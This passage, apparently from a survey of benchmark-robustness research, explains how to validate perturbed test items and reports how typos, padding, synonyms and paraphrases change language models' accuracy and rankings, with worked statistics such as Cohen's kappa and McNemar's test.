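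In longer texts, a changed word may not affect the answer. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, show a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" the reviewer has seen. One program changed the word to "neatest". Readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, presumably because the rest of it was clearly negative. Another program produced "the dullest cinema i ve always observed". Readers recognised that version as negative too, but rated its naturalness at only 1.5 out of 5.

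The wording of the question put to raters affects their ratings. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, has a template that asks people to rate the similarity of two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Embedding scores have the same weakness. Morris and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the changes "preserve the original meaning", and proposed accepting an item only if its average rating was at least 4.

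A question's wording can also lead researchers to misread the replies. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant that there were no errors. They report that people suspected tampering in 73.0% of the altered texts without grammar errors but only 44.6% of those with errors. They also report that people saw fewer errors when a program had changed more words, although a grammar checker found more. They suggest that people and grammar checkers judge errors differently. But both results would be unsurprising if the analysis had counted "yes" as meaning that there were errors, so the grammar figures should be read with caution.

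### A protocol from sampling to rejection

The tester first draws items at random from each combination of benchmark and perturbation type, because a single sample from the whole set might contain only a few items of the type that causes most faults. The tester should also choose items without regard to how models answered them, because items that models got wrong are more likely to be faulty.

Testers mix in some unaltered source items as controls, since people misread clean text too. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, and never showed anyone two versions of the same text. Morris and colleagues recommend adding a few very easy items, so that testers can discard the work of anyone who gets them wrong.

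Annotators then answer each question without seeing the official answer, a model's answer or the source item. Someone who knows that the answer is copper may read an unclear question in the way that makes copper right. Otmakhova and colleagues used blind answers to correct FLUKE's answer key. Researchers can also withhold the purpose of the study, as *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) did with three students who graded model answers. Once annotators have answered blind, they should see the source item beside the altered one and judge whether the meaning is the same.

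Usually three or five people judge each item, because an odd number allows a majority vote. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) measured how much extra judges help, using English sentence pairs each judged by about 20 people. One person agreed with the majority of the remaining judges on 86.9% of pairs, a panel of three on 91.9% and a panel of five on 93.4%. If people made mistakes independently, a panel of three would have reached about 95%. Many readers apparently misjudge or disagree about some pairs, and a larger panel helps less with those.

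Crowd workers can judge whether a film review is positive, but checking a graduate chemistry question requires a chemist. When crowd workers are suitable, the tester can train and select them. For *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave each worker 20 practice items, showed the correct answer after each one, and admitted only those who got at least 85% right.

The tester must decide in advance how to settle disagreements. A majority vote is quick, while a discussion or an extra expert can reveal why people disagreed. An "unsure" option helps because people forced to choose may guess the intended answer to an ambiguous question, which makes the question look fair. Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least four of five people chose its original label.

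A faulty item can often be repaired. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that lets reviewers accept, edit or reject each generated item. In that paper, a model rewrote 16 records of AI agents at work so that each would break a rule, and reviewers had to edit 14 of them. Repairing or deleting the faulty items in a sample doesn't fix the items nobody read, so the tester also needs a rule for the whole perturbation type, such as reading every item if more than 5% of the sample is faulty.

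### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two annotators often disagree about which items are fair, their verdicts are a poor basis for a validity rate. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they agree, but two people who call nearly everything fair will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if each person gave out the same number of verdicts at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two people check 100 items:

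| | B: fair | B: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **A: fair** | 80 | 6 |
| **A: faulty** | 4 | 10 |

They agree on 90 items, so *p*ₒ = 0.90. A calls 86% of the items fair and B calls 84% fair, so *p*ₑ = 0.86 × 0.84 + 0.14 × 0.16 = 0.745. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61. By a common convention, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups of annotators.

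When faults are rare, κ can be low even though people agree on most items. Suppose two people both call 89 items fair, both call one faulty, and disagree on the other ten, five each way. They agree on 90% of items, but the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.887, so κ is only 0.11. When several verdicts are common, κ can be higher even with less raw agreement. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a person and a language model sorted 50 model errors into three categories and agreed on 39, or 78%. There κ was 0.633, because chance would have produced only about 40% agreement. A report should therefore give the raw agreement and the number of items each person rejected along with κ. Even a high κ shows only that people agree, and they may all have overlooked the same fault.

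### How much a clean sample can show

Suppose annotators read 100 items and find no faults. The fault rate *p* in the full set may still be above zero. The probability that *n* random items are all fair is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 100 items this gives 2.95%, so a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a fault rate of about 3% at 95% confidence.

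| Items read, no faults found | Highest fault rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limit applies only to the set the tester sampled. Finding no faults in 100 items with typos doesn't show whether paraphrased items are sound. If a sample of 100 contains five faulty items, the fault rate in the full set could be between about 2% and 11%.

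The calculation also assumes that annotators notice every fault. If they notice only a share *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*n* × *s*). In the sentence pairs that Tang and Qu studied, a single judge caught 47% of the pairs whose official label most people rejected. At that detection rate, if annotators found no faults in a sample of 100, the upper limit on the fault rate would be about 6%.

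### Human checks of search programs, 2020–2023

The best-known human studies of altered text date from when researchers mostly used search programs such as TextFooler to attack small classifiers. Morris and colleagues studied TextFooler and a similar program that evolves its changes over many generations. For each program and dataset, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. On the five-point scale for preserving meaning, TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the other program's averaged 2.70, both well short of 4. In a separate task, people correctly distinguished original film-review sentences from altered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

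The team then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and added a grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average rating for preserved meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18. The share of reviews on which the program could fool BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%, and on four other datasets it fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Many of the program's earlier successes had depended on bad substitutions. But strict limits also exclude fair substitutes, so rewordings that fool BERT may exist for more than 10.6% of the reviews.

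Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could perturb text better than programs. They asked 43 crowd workers to change single words in 170 film reviews so that a classifier would mislabel them, while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. The workers saw the classifier's prediction after every attempt and got a wrong prediction for 48.8% of the reviews. Other people judged that only 58% of these successful versions still had the original sentiment, against 82% to 93% for four search programs. Most comparisons of naturalness showed no significant difference between the workers' versions and the programs'. The workers knew they had to preserve the meaning, but the feedback on screen encouraged them to change the prediction, and the easiest way to do that is to change the sentiment. Someone else therefore needs to check perturbations that people write.

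The harshest result comes from Wang and colleagues, who applied automatic attacks to five language tasks and found that only about 10% of the altered items passed their checks. They say the other 90% changed the meaning or misled annotators, but automatic filters had removed most of those before anyone read them. The filters discarded 60% to 80% of the altered items, either because they failed to fool other models or because too many words had changed. Annotators then rejected 30% to 40% of the remainder because they disagreed on the label and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Since annotators accepted roughly a third to a half of what they read, the 10% figure is the yield of the whole process and shouldn't be read as the share of altered items that were valid.

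The filters probably also raised the share of flawed items. Wang and colleagues kept only items that fooled all three models they used. If a perturbation changes a text's meaning, any competent model should change its answer too, and it is then counted as fooled because its answer no longer matches the original one.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 378 participants, more than 3,000 texts and nine search programs. Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews. They took the remaining 28.14% as cases where the change altered people's understanding, but participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 points of the error. The share of correct labels ranged from 55.4% for two of the programs to 87.5% for another, and for four of the nine it did not differ significantly from the share for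 unaltered text.

Naturalness was a bigger problem. Participants suspected that a computer had changed 60.33% of the altered texts, against 21.43% of the originals. They labelled 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler correctly, but suspected 61.5% of them. Such texts can be used to test whether a model can read odd wording, but they poorly imitate what customers write.

All four studies included TextFooler, with very different results:

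| Study | Texts | What people judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Film and business reviews | Whether the changes preserved the meaning | 3.28 out of 5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Short film reviews | Whether four of five people chose the original label, after automatic filters | About 9% survived |
| Mozes and colleagues | Film reviews | Whether the average rating had the original sentiment | 93% |
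| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Whether one person gave the original label | 85.9%, against 88.78% for unaltered text |

A review can lose part of its meaning and still be clearly negative, which explains how the same program can score badly on preserving meaning but well on preserving sentiment. These figures all depend on more than TextFooler itself.

### How Brittlebench checked its items

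Recent benchmarks mostly use fixed perturbations and general chat models, and language models do much of the checking. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as acceptable if it keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information needed to reach it. The checks concentrated on the four kinds of change most likely to break a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 served as the LLM judge, meaning a language model used to grade or check text. It examined 100 items for each kind of change in each of six benchmarks, or 2,400 in all. Three experts labelled 35 items for each combination of change and benchmark. Both the experts and the judge first labelled whether the change had damaged crucial information, then named the kind of damage.

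GPT-5 found five faults in 2,400 items, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. In some, a program had split or altered a phrase such as "greater than". In others, it had deleted a word such as "of" or "to" that expressed the relation between two quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two kinds of change, so at least one of the four combinations had two or more faults in its 100 items. The overall fault rate of about 0.2% therefore hides a rate of at least 2% in one combination.

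The 99.8% preservation rate is the judge's figure. Romanou and colleagues don't report how many items the experts rejected, but they do report that the experts and the judge agreed on 94.0% of the labels. If the judge flagged almost nothing, most of the remaining 6% must be items that the judge approved but the experts considered damaged. The preservation rate by human standards would then be closer to 94% than to 99.8%.

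The agreement among the experts is harder to interpret. They agreed on 89.2% of labels, with a κ of 0.714. These figures imply a chance agreement of 0.62, which two people reach if each rejects about a quarter of the items. Experts who rejected that many could not also have agreed 94% of the time with a judge that rejected almost none. The κ is a version meant for ordered scales, so it may cover more than a yes-or-no label. A count of rejected items would resolve the discrepancy.

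Romanou and colleagues also report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and altered questions. This adds little evidence that the questions kept their meaning, since Cao's negated sentences were about as similar to their originals when measured with other embedding models.

They checked paraphrases separately. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and three AI experts rated them from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Because kappa is unstable when nearly all ratings are high, the team added some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, and got a kappa of 0.781. The poor paraphrases tested whether the experts were using the whole scale, but they also made kappa higher than it would have been on the real paraphrases alone.

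### Why search programs produce more faults

Even if the experts rejected 6% of Brittlebench's items, that is far below the 68% or more that people rejected from each search program in the study by Chen, Gao and colleagues. One reason is that a search keeps only the changes that alter a model's answer. Suppose a program tries 1,000 changes and 20 of them reverse the meaning. A good model correctly changes its answer on all 20, and it also makes mistakes on 29 of the 980 fair versions. The search keeps only these 49 texts, so 41% of its output is faulty. A fixed perturbation keeps all 1,000, of which only 2% are faulty.

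Validity rates also depend on the criterion. Morris and colleagues asked whether the meaning was intact, and required an average rating close to "agree". Brittlebench required only that the question could still lead to the same answer. Its default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt, so a typical question contains many errors. A patient reader may still recover the answer, but few people would call the text natural, and the team did not ask whether it was. A validity rate of 99.8% under this criterion therefore doesn't show that the questions resemble ordinary typing.

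### Can a language model replace the annotators?

A language model can check every item in a large test set for a small fraction of what people cost, and there is evidence that it does some of this work well. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's o1 review 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, along with the answer key and sample responses. People had found about 30 of the items invalid. When the model called an item invalid, it was right 98% of the time. But 93.3% of the invalid items had grading faults, such as a scoring program that rejects a correct answer. Only about two had an ambiguous question or a wrong key, which are the faults a perturbation can introduce. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how many faults the model missed.

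Tang and Qu measured how often language models miss labels that people reject. They used minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with a label for the one that should sound better. In 19 of the 348 pairs in an English set, at most half the human judges had supported the label. Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna choose the better sentence in each pair. The models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, as often as a panel of five people or slightly more often, but a checker that approved every label would also agree about 94% of the time. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the labels that people rejected, compared with 47% for one person.

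The English estimates are rough because they are based on only 19 disputed labels. In a Quebec French set with 112 disputed labels, the models caught 38% to 46% of them, while one person caught 50%. In both languages, the models caught more when asked to rate each sentence separately, but they also flagged many good pairs.

*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes the usual test for approving an LLM judge, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025. At least three people label the same items. The tester leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the rest. The model passes if it does better than more than half of the people. This is sensible for ordinary labelling, but when nearly all items are fair, a model can agree with people very well and still miss most of the faults. The tester needs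 to know what share of the faults the model catches, and that requires a set of items that people have already found faulty.

When a model checks the items, wrongly flagging good ones can distort the results, because deleting them can raise measured accuracy. Tang and Qu tested ten open models of up to 9 billion parameters on grammar pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that their main LLM checker flagged than on those it approved. Deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. A Dutch set showed the same pattern, with a gap of 13.4 points and a smaller rise of 1.6 points. The checker and the tested models may have trouble with the same sentences because they learned from similar text, though the study can't confirm this. Judging grammar is a different task from judging whether a question still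 has the same answer, so the effects may differ in size on perturbed benchmarks.

LLM judges can be sensitive to the same changes they are supposed to check. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks by altering the answers the judges had to grade. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks where the team tested layout-only changes, such as extra spaces, blank lines or indentation, the judges did worst on those changes. Most tests used just ten items, so the exact scores mean little.

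The risk is greatest when one model family writes the perturbations, checks them and takes the test. Suppose a model writes a paraphrase that can be read two ways. It may pick the intended reading both when it checks the item and when it answers, so the item looks fair and the model looks robust, while a model that picks the other reading is marked wrong. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o both wrote and graded the paraphrases. Its grades matched the experts' rounded average rating 83.3% of the time, but the rank correlation was only 0.447, so it was mediocre at telling better paraphrases from worse ones. GPT-5 checked the word-level changes and was also one of the models tested.

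Using a checker from another company removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but models from different companies may still miss the same errors. Tang and Qu had their three models, each from a different developer, vote as a panel, which caught only 11% of the disputed English labels. In the English and French sets, the pairs that each checker flagged were harder for all ten tested models, regardless of who developed them.

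An LLM judge is better used to decide which questions people read first. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them. People should also read a random sample of the approved items, because any faults the judge missed are there. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 1,000 perturbed questions, and annotators read those 60 and a random 300 of the other 940. If they find no faults in the 300, the fault rate among the approved items is probably below 1%, or about nine questions at most, provided the annotators notice the faults in what they read.

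## What have perturbed benchmarks found in recent models?

Recent language models still lose accuracy when testers change the wording of a benchmark, but the size of the loss depends on the kind of change. In most models, a fluent paraphrase of the question lowers accuracy by about a point or less. Heavy typos lower it by four to nine points, and a row of quotation marks around the question has reduced it by more than 20 points in some open models. Whether such changes also reorder a leaderboard depends largely on how a study measures reordering.

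### Testing whether a drop is more than chance

Consider again the invented model that flipped from right to wrong on 80 of 1,000 items and from wrong to right on 30. Its accuracy drop is five points. McNemar's test measures how surprising this imbalance would be if flips in both directions were equally likely. With *b* flips from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right,

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

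Here the value is 50² / 110 = 22.7. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 22.7 about twice in a million. Items that the model got right both times or wrong both times don't affect the value. If the model had gone from right to wrong on 8 of 100 items and from wrong to right on 3, the drop would still be five points, but the value would be only 2.3, and the tester couldn't rule out chance.

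On a very large benchmark, even a small drop can be statistically significant. When Kostić and colleagues reworded 15,858 questions from MMLU, one small Llama model's score fell by 0.9 points, a drop that was significant at the 0.1% level. Testers therefore need to report the size of a drop as well as its significance.

### Comparing two leaderboards

A drop that affects every model equally leaves their order unchanged. To measure changes in order, researchers use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models:

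τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*),

where *C* is the number of pairs in the same order on both lists and *D* is the number in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ uses *d*, the number of places each of *n* models moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A rank correlation means little without the number of models and the name of the measure. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of six models, one of the 15 pairs is reversed, so Kendall's τ is 13/15 = 0.87, while Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. The same swap in a ranking of 23 models gives τ = 0.99.

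### Splitting the variance between items and wordings

When a model answers several versions of each item, its results vary for two reasons. Some items are harder than others, and some items come out right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two in Brittlebench. They score each answer *Y* as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then write

Var(*Y*) = V_item + V_prompt.

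V_item is the variance of the items' average scores. V_prompt is the variance in score between wordings of the same item, averaged over all items. If a model answers an item correctly in a share *a* of its wordings, that variance is *a*(1 − *a*) for the item. The table shows the calculation for three items with four wordings each.

| Item | Results | Average | Squared distance from the overall average (0.5) | Variance between wordings |
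|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1111 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 1010 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0000 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | **0.5** | **0.167** | **0.083** |

The total variance is 0.167 + 0.083 = 0.25. The brittleness share is the fraction of it that comes from wording, 0.083 / 0.25, or one third.

A model can have a high brittleness share and still be accurate. If a model gets 98 of 100 items right in every wording and the other two right in half their wordings, its accuracy is 99%, but its brittleness share is about 50% because nearly all its errors depend on the wording. A model that guesses at random would have a share close to 100%, because its results on each item vary and no item is easier for it than another. The share is therefore best read alongside accuracy.

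### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied perturbations to eight benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and HumanEval, in which the model writes short programs. The perturbations fall into four groups:

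- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words, merged words, split words, and two ways of adding spaces.
- Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the syntax or both.

The main results give the drop for the *worst* perturbation in each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. This overstates the loss from a typical word-level change, so the table below adds the average over all six word-level changes. All figures are for prompts without solved examples.

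| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Word-level, worst | Word-level, average | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrase, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
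| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of Brittlebench's word-level changes, heavy typos lowered most models' scores the most, while Claude Opus 4.5's score fell most with runs of extra spaces. Merging or splitting words lowered Claude's score by only 1.9 points. Two Llama models have zeros even though all three kinds of paraphrase raised their accuracy, by 1.8 to 3.2 points.

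The two commercial models, Claude and GPT-5, withstood padding much better than most open models, but had no such advantage with word-level changes. The table can't show which of the two was more robust. When Romanou and colleagues allowed for the choice of benchmarks, the 95% intervals for the worst word-level drop overlapped, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting evaluators often use to save computing costs, and its clean accuracy was below that of Qwen 3 8B. It lost at least 3.5 points on every change except padding. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, but lowered no other model's by more than 1.1. Such a uniform loss suggests that something besides the wording may have differed between the runs, though the published results don't confirm this.

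The brittleness share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each version only once, so the shares include random variation between runs. The shares also depend on the mix of perturbations, and harsher ones would raise them.

Changes in wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels on MMLU and GPQA, so they now differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Another possible explanation for GPQA is that weaker models often have to guess because the questions are so hard.

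Two perturbations together can reduce accuracy far more than one. In a case study of Qwen 3 8B on MMLU, some pairs reduced accuracy by up to 45%, and the result depended on which perturbation came first. One perturbation rarely offset the loss of accuracy from another.

Romanou and colleagues tested two open models on the two benchmarks that require written answers. On HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen 3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the programs would not run. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama's by 11.8 points from a clean score of 53.8%. That clean score is suspiciously low, because Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured 82.6% on GSM8K problems for the much smaller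 Llama 3.1 8B, which they told to reason step by step. When a prompt brings out so little of a model's ability, the effect of a perturbation is hard to interpret.

### Synonyms and syntax in 23 models

Kostić and colleagues compared two kinds of rewording across 23 models, from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to Qwen 3 235B. The commercial models included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average drops on their three benchmarks.

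| Benchmark | Measure | Synonyms | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | F1, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. On MMLU, the drop in scores after synonym replacement was significant at the 0.1% level for 22 of the 23 models. The exception was the smallest Gemma model, which scored 13.3% on the original questions, worse than guessing.

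Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. But synonyms did much more harm than syntactic changes only on MMLU, where the program reworded the answer options as well as the questions. On SQuAD, where the program had to leave the answer unchanged, synonyms did only slightly more harm.

### Why forced synonyms do more harm than paraphrases

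The two studies appear to conflict on changes of vocabulary. In Brittlebench, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell by 0.8 points when GPT-4o changed the vocabulary. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, the same model's MMLU score fell by 9.3 points when words were replaced with synonyms. The two studies nearly agree on syntax, with drops of 0.9 and 1.6 points respectively. Brittlebench's figures are averages over six benchmarks, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference for synonyms.

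The rewriting models were given different tasks. A model asked to paraphrase can keep any word that has no good substitute and tends to choose common phrasing, while a model told to replace words with synonyms must drop the usual word even when the alternative is less natural. The options in the question about Maslow lost the standard name of his theory this way. Brittlebench paraphrased only the question. Some of the 7.72 points may therefore reflect items damaged by the rewriting.

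Romanou and colleagues offer two other explanations for the mild effect of paraphrases. A language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier, or models may do better on text that a model wrote. The second explanation can't be enough on its own, because a language model also wrote the synonyms that lowered performance. A test that forced synonyms into the questions but left the answer options unchanged would help separate these causes.

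Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of paraphrases, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which also left the answer options unchanged. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 models on them. On average, a model chose the same option for the original question and all five paraphrases in 70% to 85% of cases.

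Most models scored lower on paraphrases than on the original wording. Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 random test sets per benchmark, each with one version of every question, and compared each model's scores on these sets with its score on the original wording. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording, one did worse, and five had original scores within the middle half of their random-set scores. These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size, because with thousands of questions the random-set scores lie close together and a model can count as worse after a very small drop.

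The study also shows why consistent answers don't prove ability. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79). Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as would happen if each always chose the same option number. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent even though its answers didn't depend on the questions.

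### Do perturbations change the ranking of models?

In Brittlebench, a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Kostić and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, and Lunardi and colleagues found ones above 0.9 on every benchmark. These results are compatible because the 63% includes even the smallest changes in ranking.

On MMLU, the leaderboards before and after synonym substitution had a τ of 0.98, which means that only two or three of the 253 pairs among the 23 models changed order. Brittlebench would still count that ranking as changed, along with the other five that Kostić and colleagues compared, because none of their correlations was exactly 1. Many of the changes counted in Brittlebench were also minor. The average ρ was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typos, and swapping two neighbouring models is enough to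 lower ρ from 1 to 0.94.

Padding had a larger effect. The average ρ was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for blank lines, about the value you get when one model falls from second place to fifth. Quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 16.5 points and the smaller Qwen 3 4B's by only 7.2, so the smaller model overtook it on average. Rankings were more stable when the prompt included a few solved examples.

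Rankings also change more easily when models have similar scores. On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues measured scores from 13% to 86%, so a drop of a few points seldom moved one model past another. On SQuAD, ten of the 23 models had F1 scores between 87.2 and 90.7. Replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1 nano from 8th place to 12th, and changing the syntax moved the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 14th to 9th. Someone can therefore mostly trust the leaderboard when choosing among models of very different quality, but not when choosing between two models ranked next to each other.

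### Right in every wording, or in at least one

A model's average score over several wordings can hide how often it gets a question right in one wording and wrong in another, which matters to users. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested about 20 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on questions that each had at least five wordings. For each question, they calculated the share of wordings that the model got right. On MMLU, the typical model got 37% of questions right in some wordings and wrong in others. On GSM8K, the figure was between 20% and 24%.

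If a model succeeds on a share *A* of a question's possible wordings, its chance of succeeding on all of *k* randomly chosen wordings is *A*ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding on at least one is 1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ. Suppose one model has *A* = 0.5 on every question, and another has *A* = 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest. Both average 50%. With five wordings per question, the first model succeeds at least once on 97% of questions but every time on only 3%. The second scores 50% on both measures.

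Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average scores were within two points. In 53% of those pairs, one model did better on a lenient measure, which required at least one success in five, and the other did better on a strict measure, which required all five. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B led Llama 3.1 8B by 10.0 points on the strict measure but trailed it by 9.3 on the lenient one. The strict measure suits a system whose errors go unnoticed, and the lenient one suits a programmer who can run a test and try again.

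Rankings of models by original accuracy and by average accuracy over all wordings agreed closely, with τ between 0.90 and 0.99. Agreement was lower, with τ between 0.56 and 0.85, when Faghih and colleagues compared a ranking by the share of questions each model got right in every wording with a ranking by the share it got right in at least one.

A worst-case score, which counts a problem as solved only if the model gets every version right, depends on how many wordings a tester tries. Thakur and colleagues gave eight open models about 20 versions of each problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, 99.2% when one correct answer was enough, and 38.2% when it had to get every version right. Even a model with an independent 5% chance of failing on each version would get 21 out of 21 right on only 34% of problems. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only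 when they are based on the same number of versions.

Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more correct answers to rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. Much of this follows from the starting scores, since a model that begins at 93% can gain at most seven points. Some of the changes were also drastic. The most harmful one turned a problem into a series of smaller questions and made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong. In the published example, a problem about the thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. The printed extract of the new version contains none of the measurements. Only language models checked these items, so the share of faulty ones is unknown.

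### Does size make a model more robust?

Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, with a correlation of 0.84 between the drop and the logarithm of model size. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.67. They conclude that size can be a disadvantage on some tasks.

A simpler explanation for the MMLU result is that a small model that is mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a fairer measure divides the drop by the model's original accuracy above 25%. Qwen 3 4B fell by 9.7 points from 66.0%, losing 24% of its advantage over guessing. Qwen 3 235B fell by 9.4 points from 85.5% and lost 16%. The Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters lost 21%, and the one with 70 billion lost 17%. By this measure, larger models were somewhat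 more robust on MMLU as well, though they still lost a good deal.

Other recent studies give mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text. Its heavier edits lowered overall accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points, and the larger models in each family lost less. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested small open models, found no clear relation between size and robustness.

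High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 open models could identify what a user wanted from a short request. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests from the main test set, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy almost nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5 7B. Putting the requests in lower case did not measurably lower accuracy.

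### Rewritten instructions with open-ended answers

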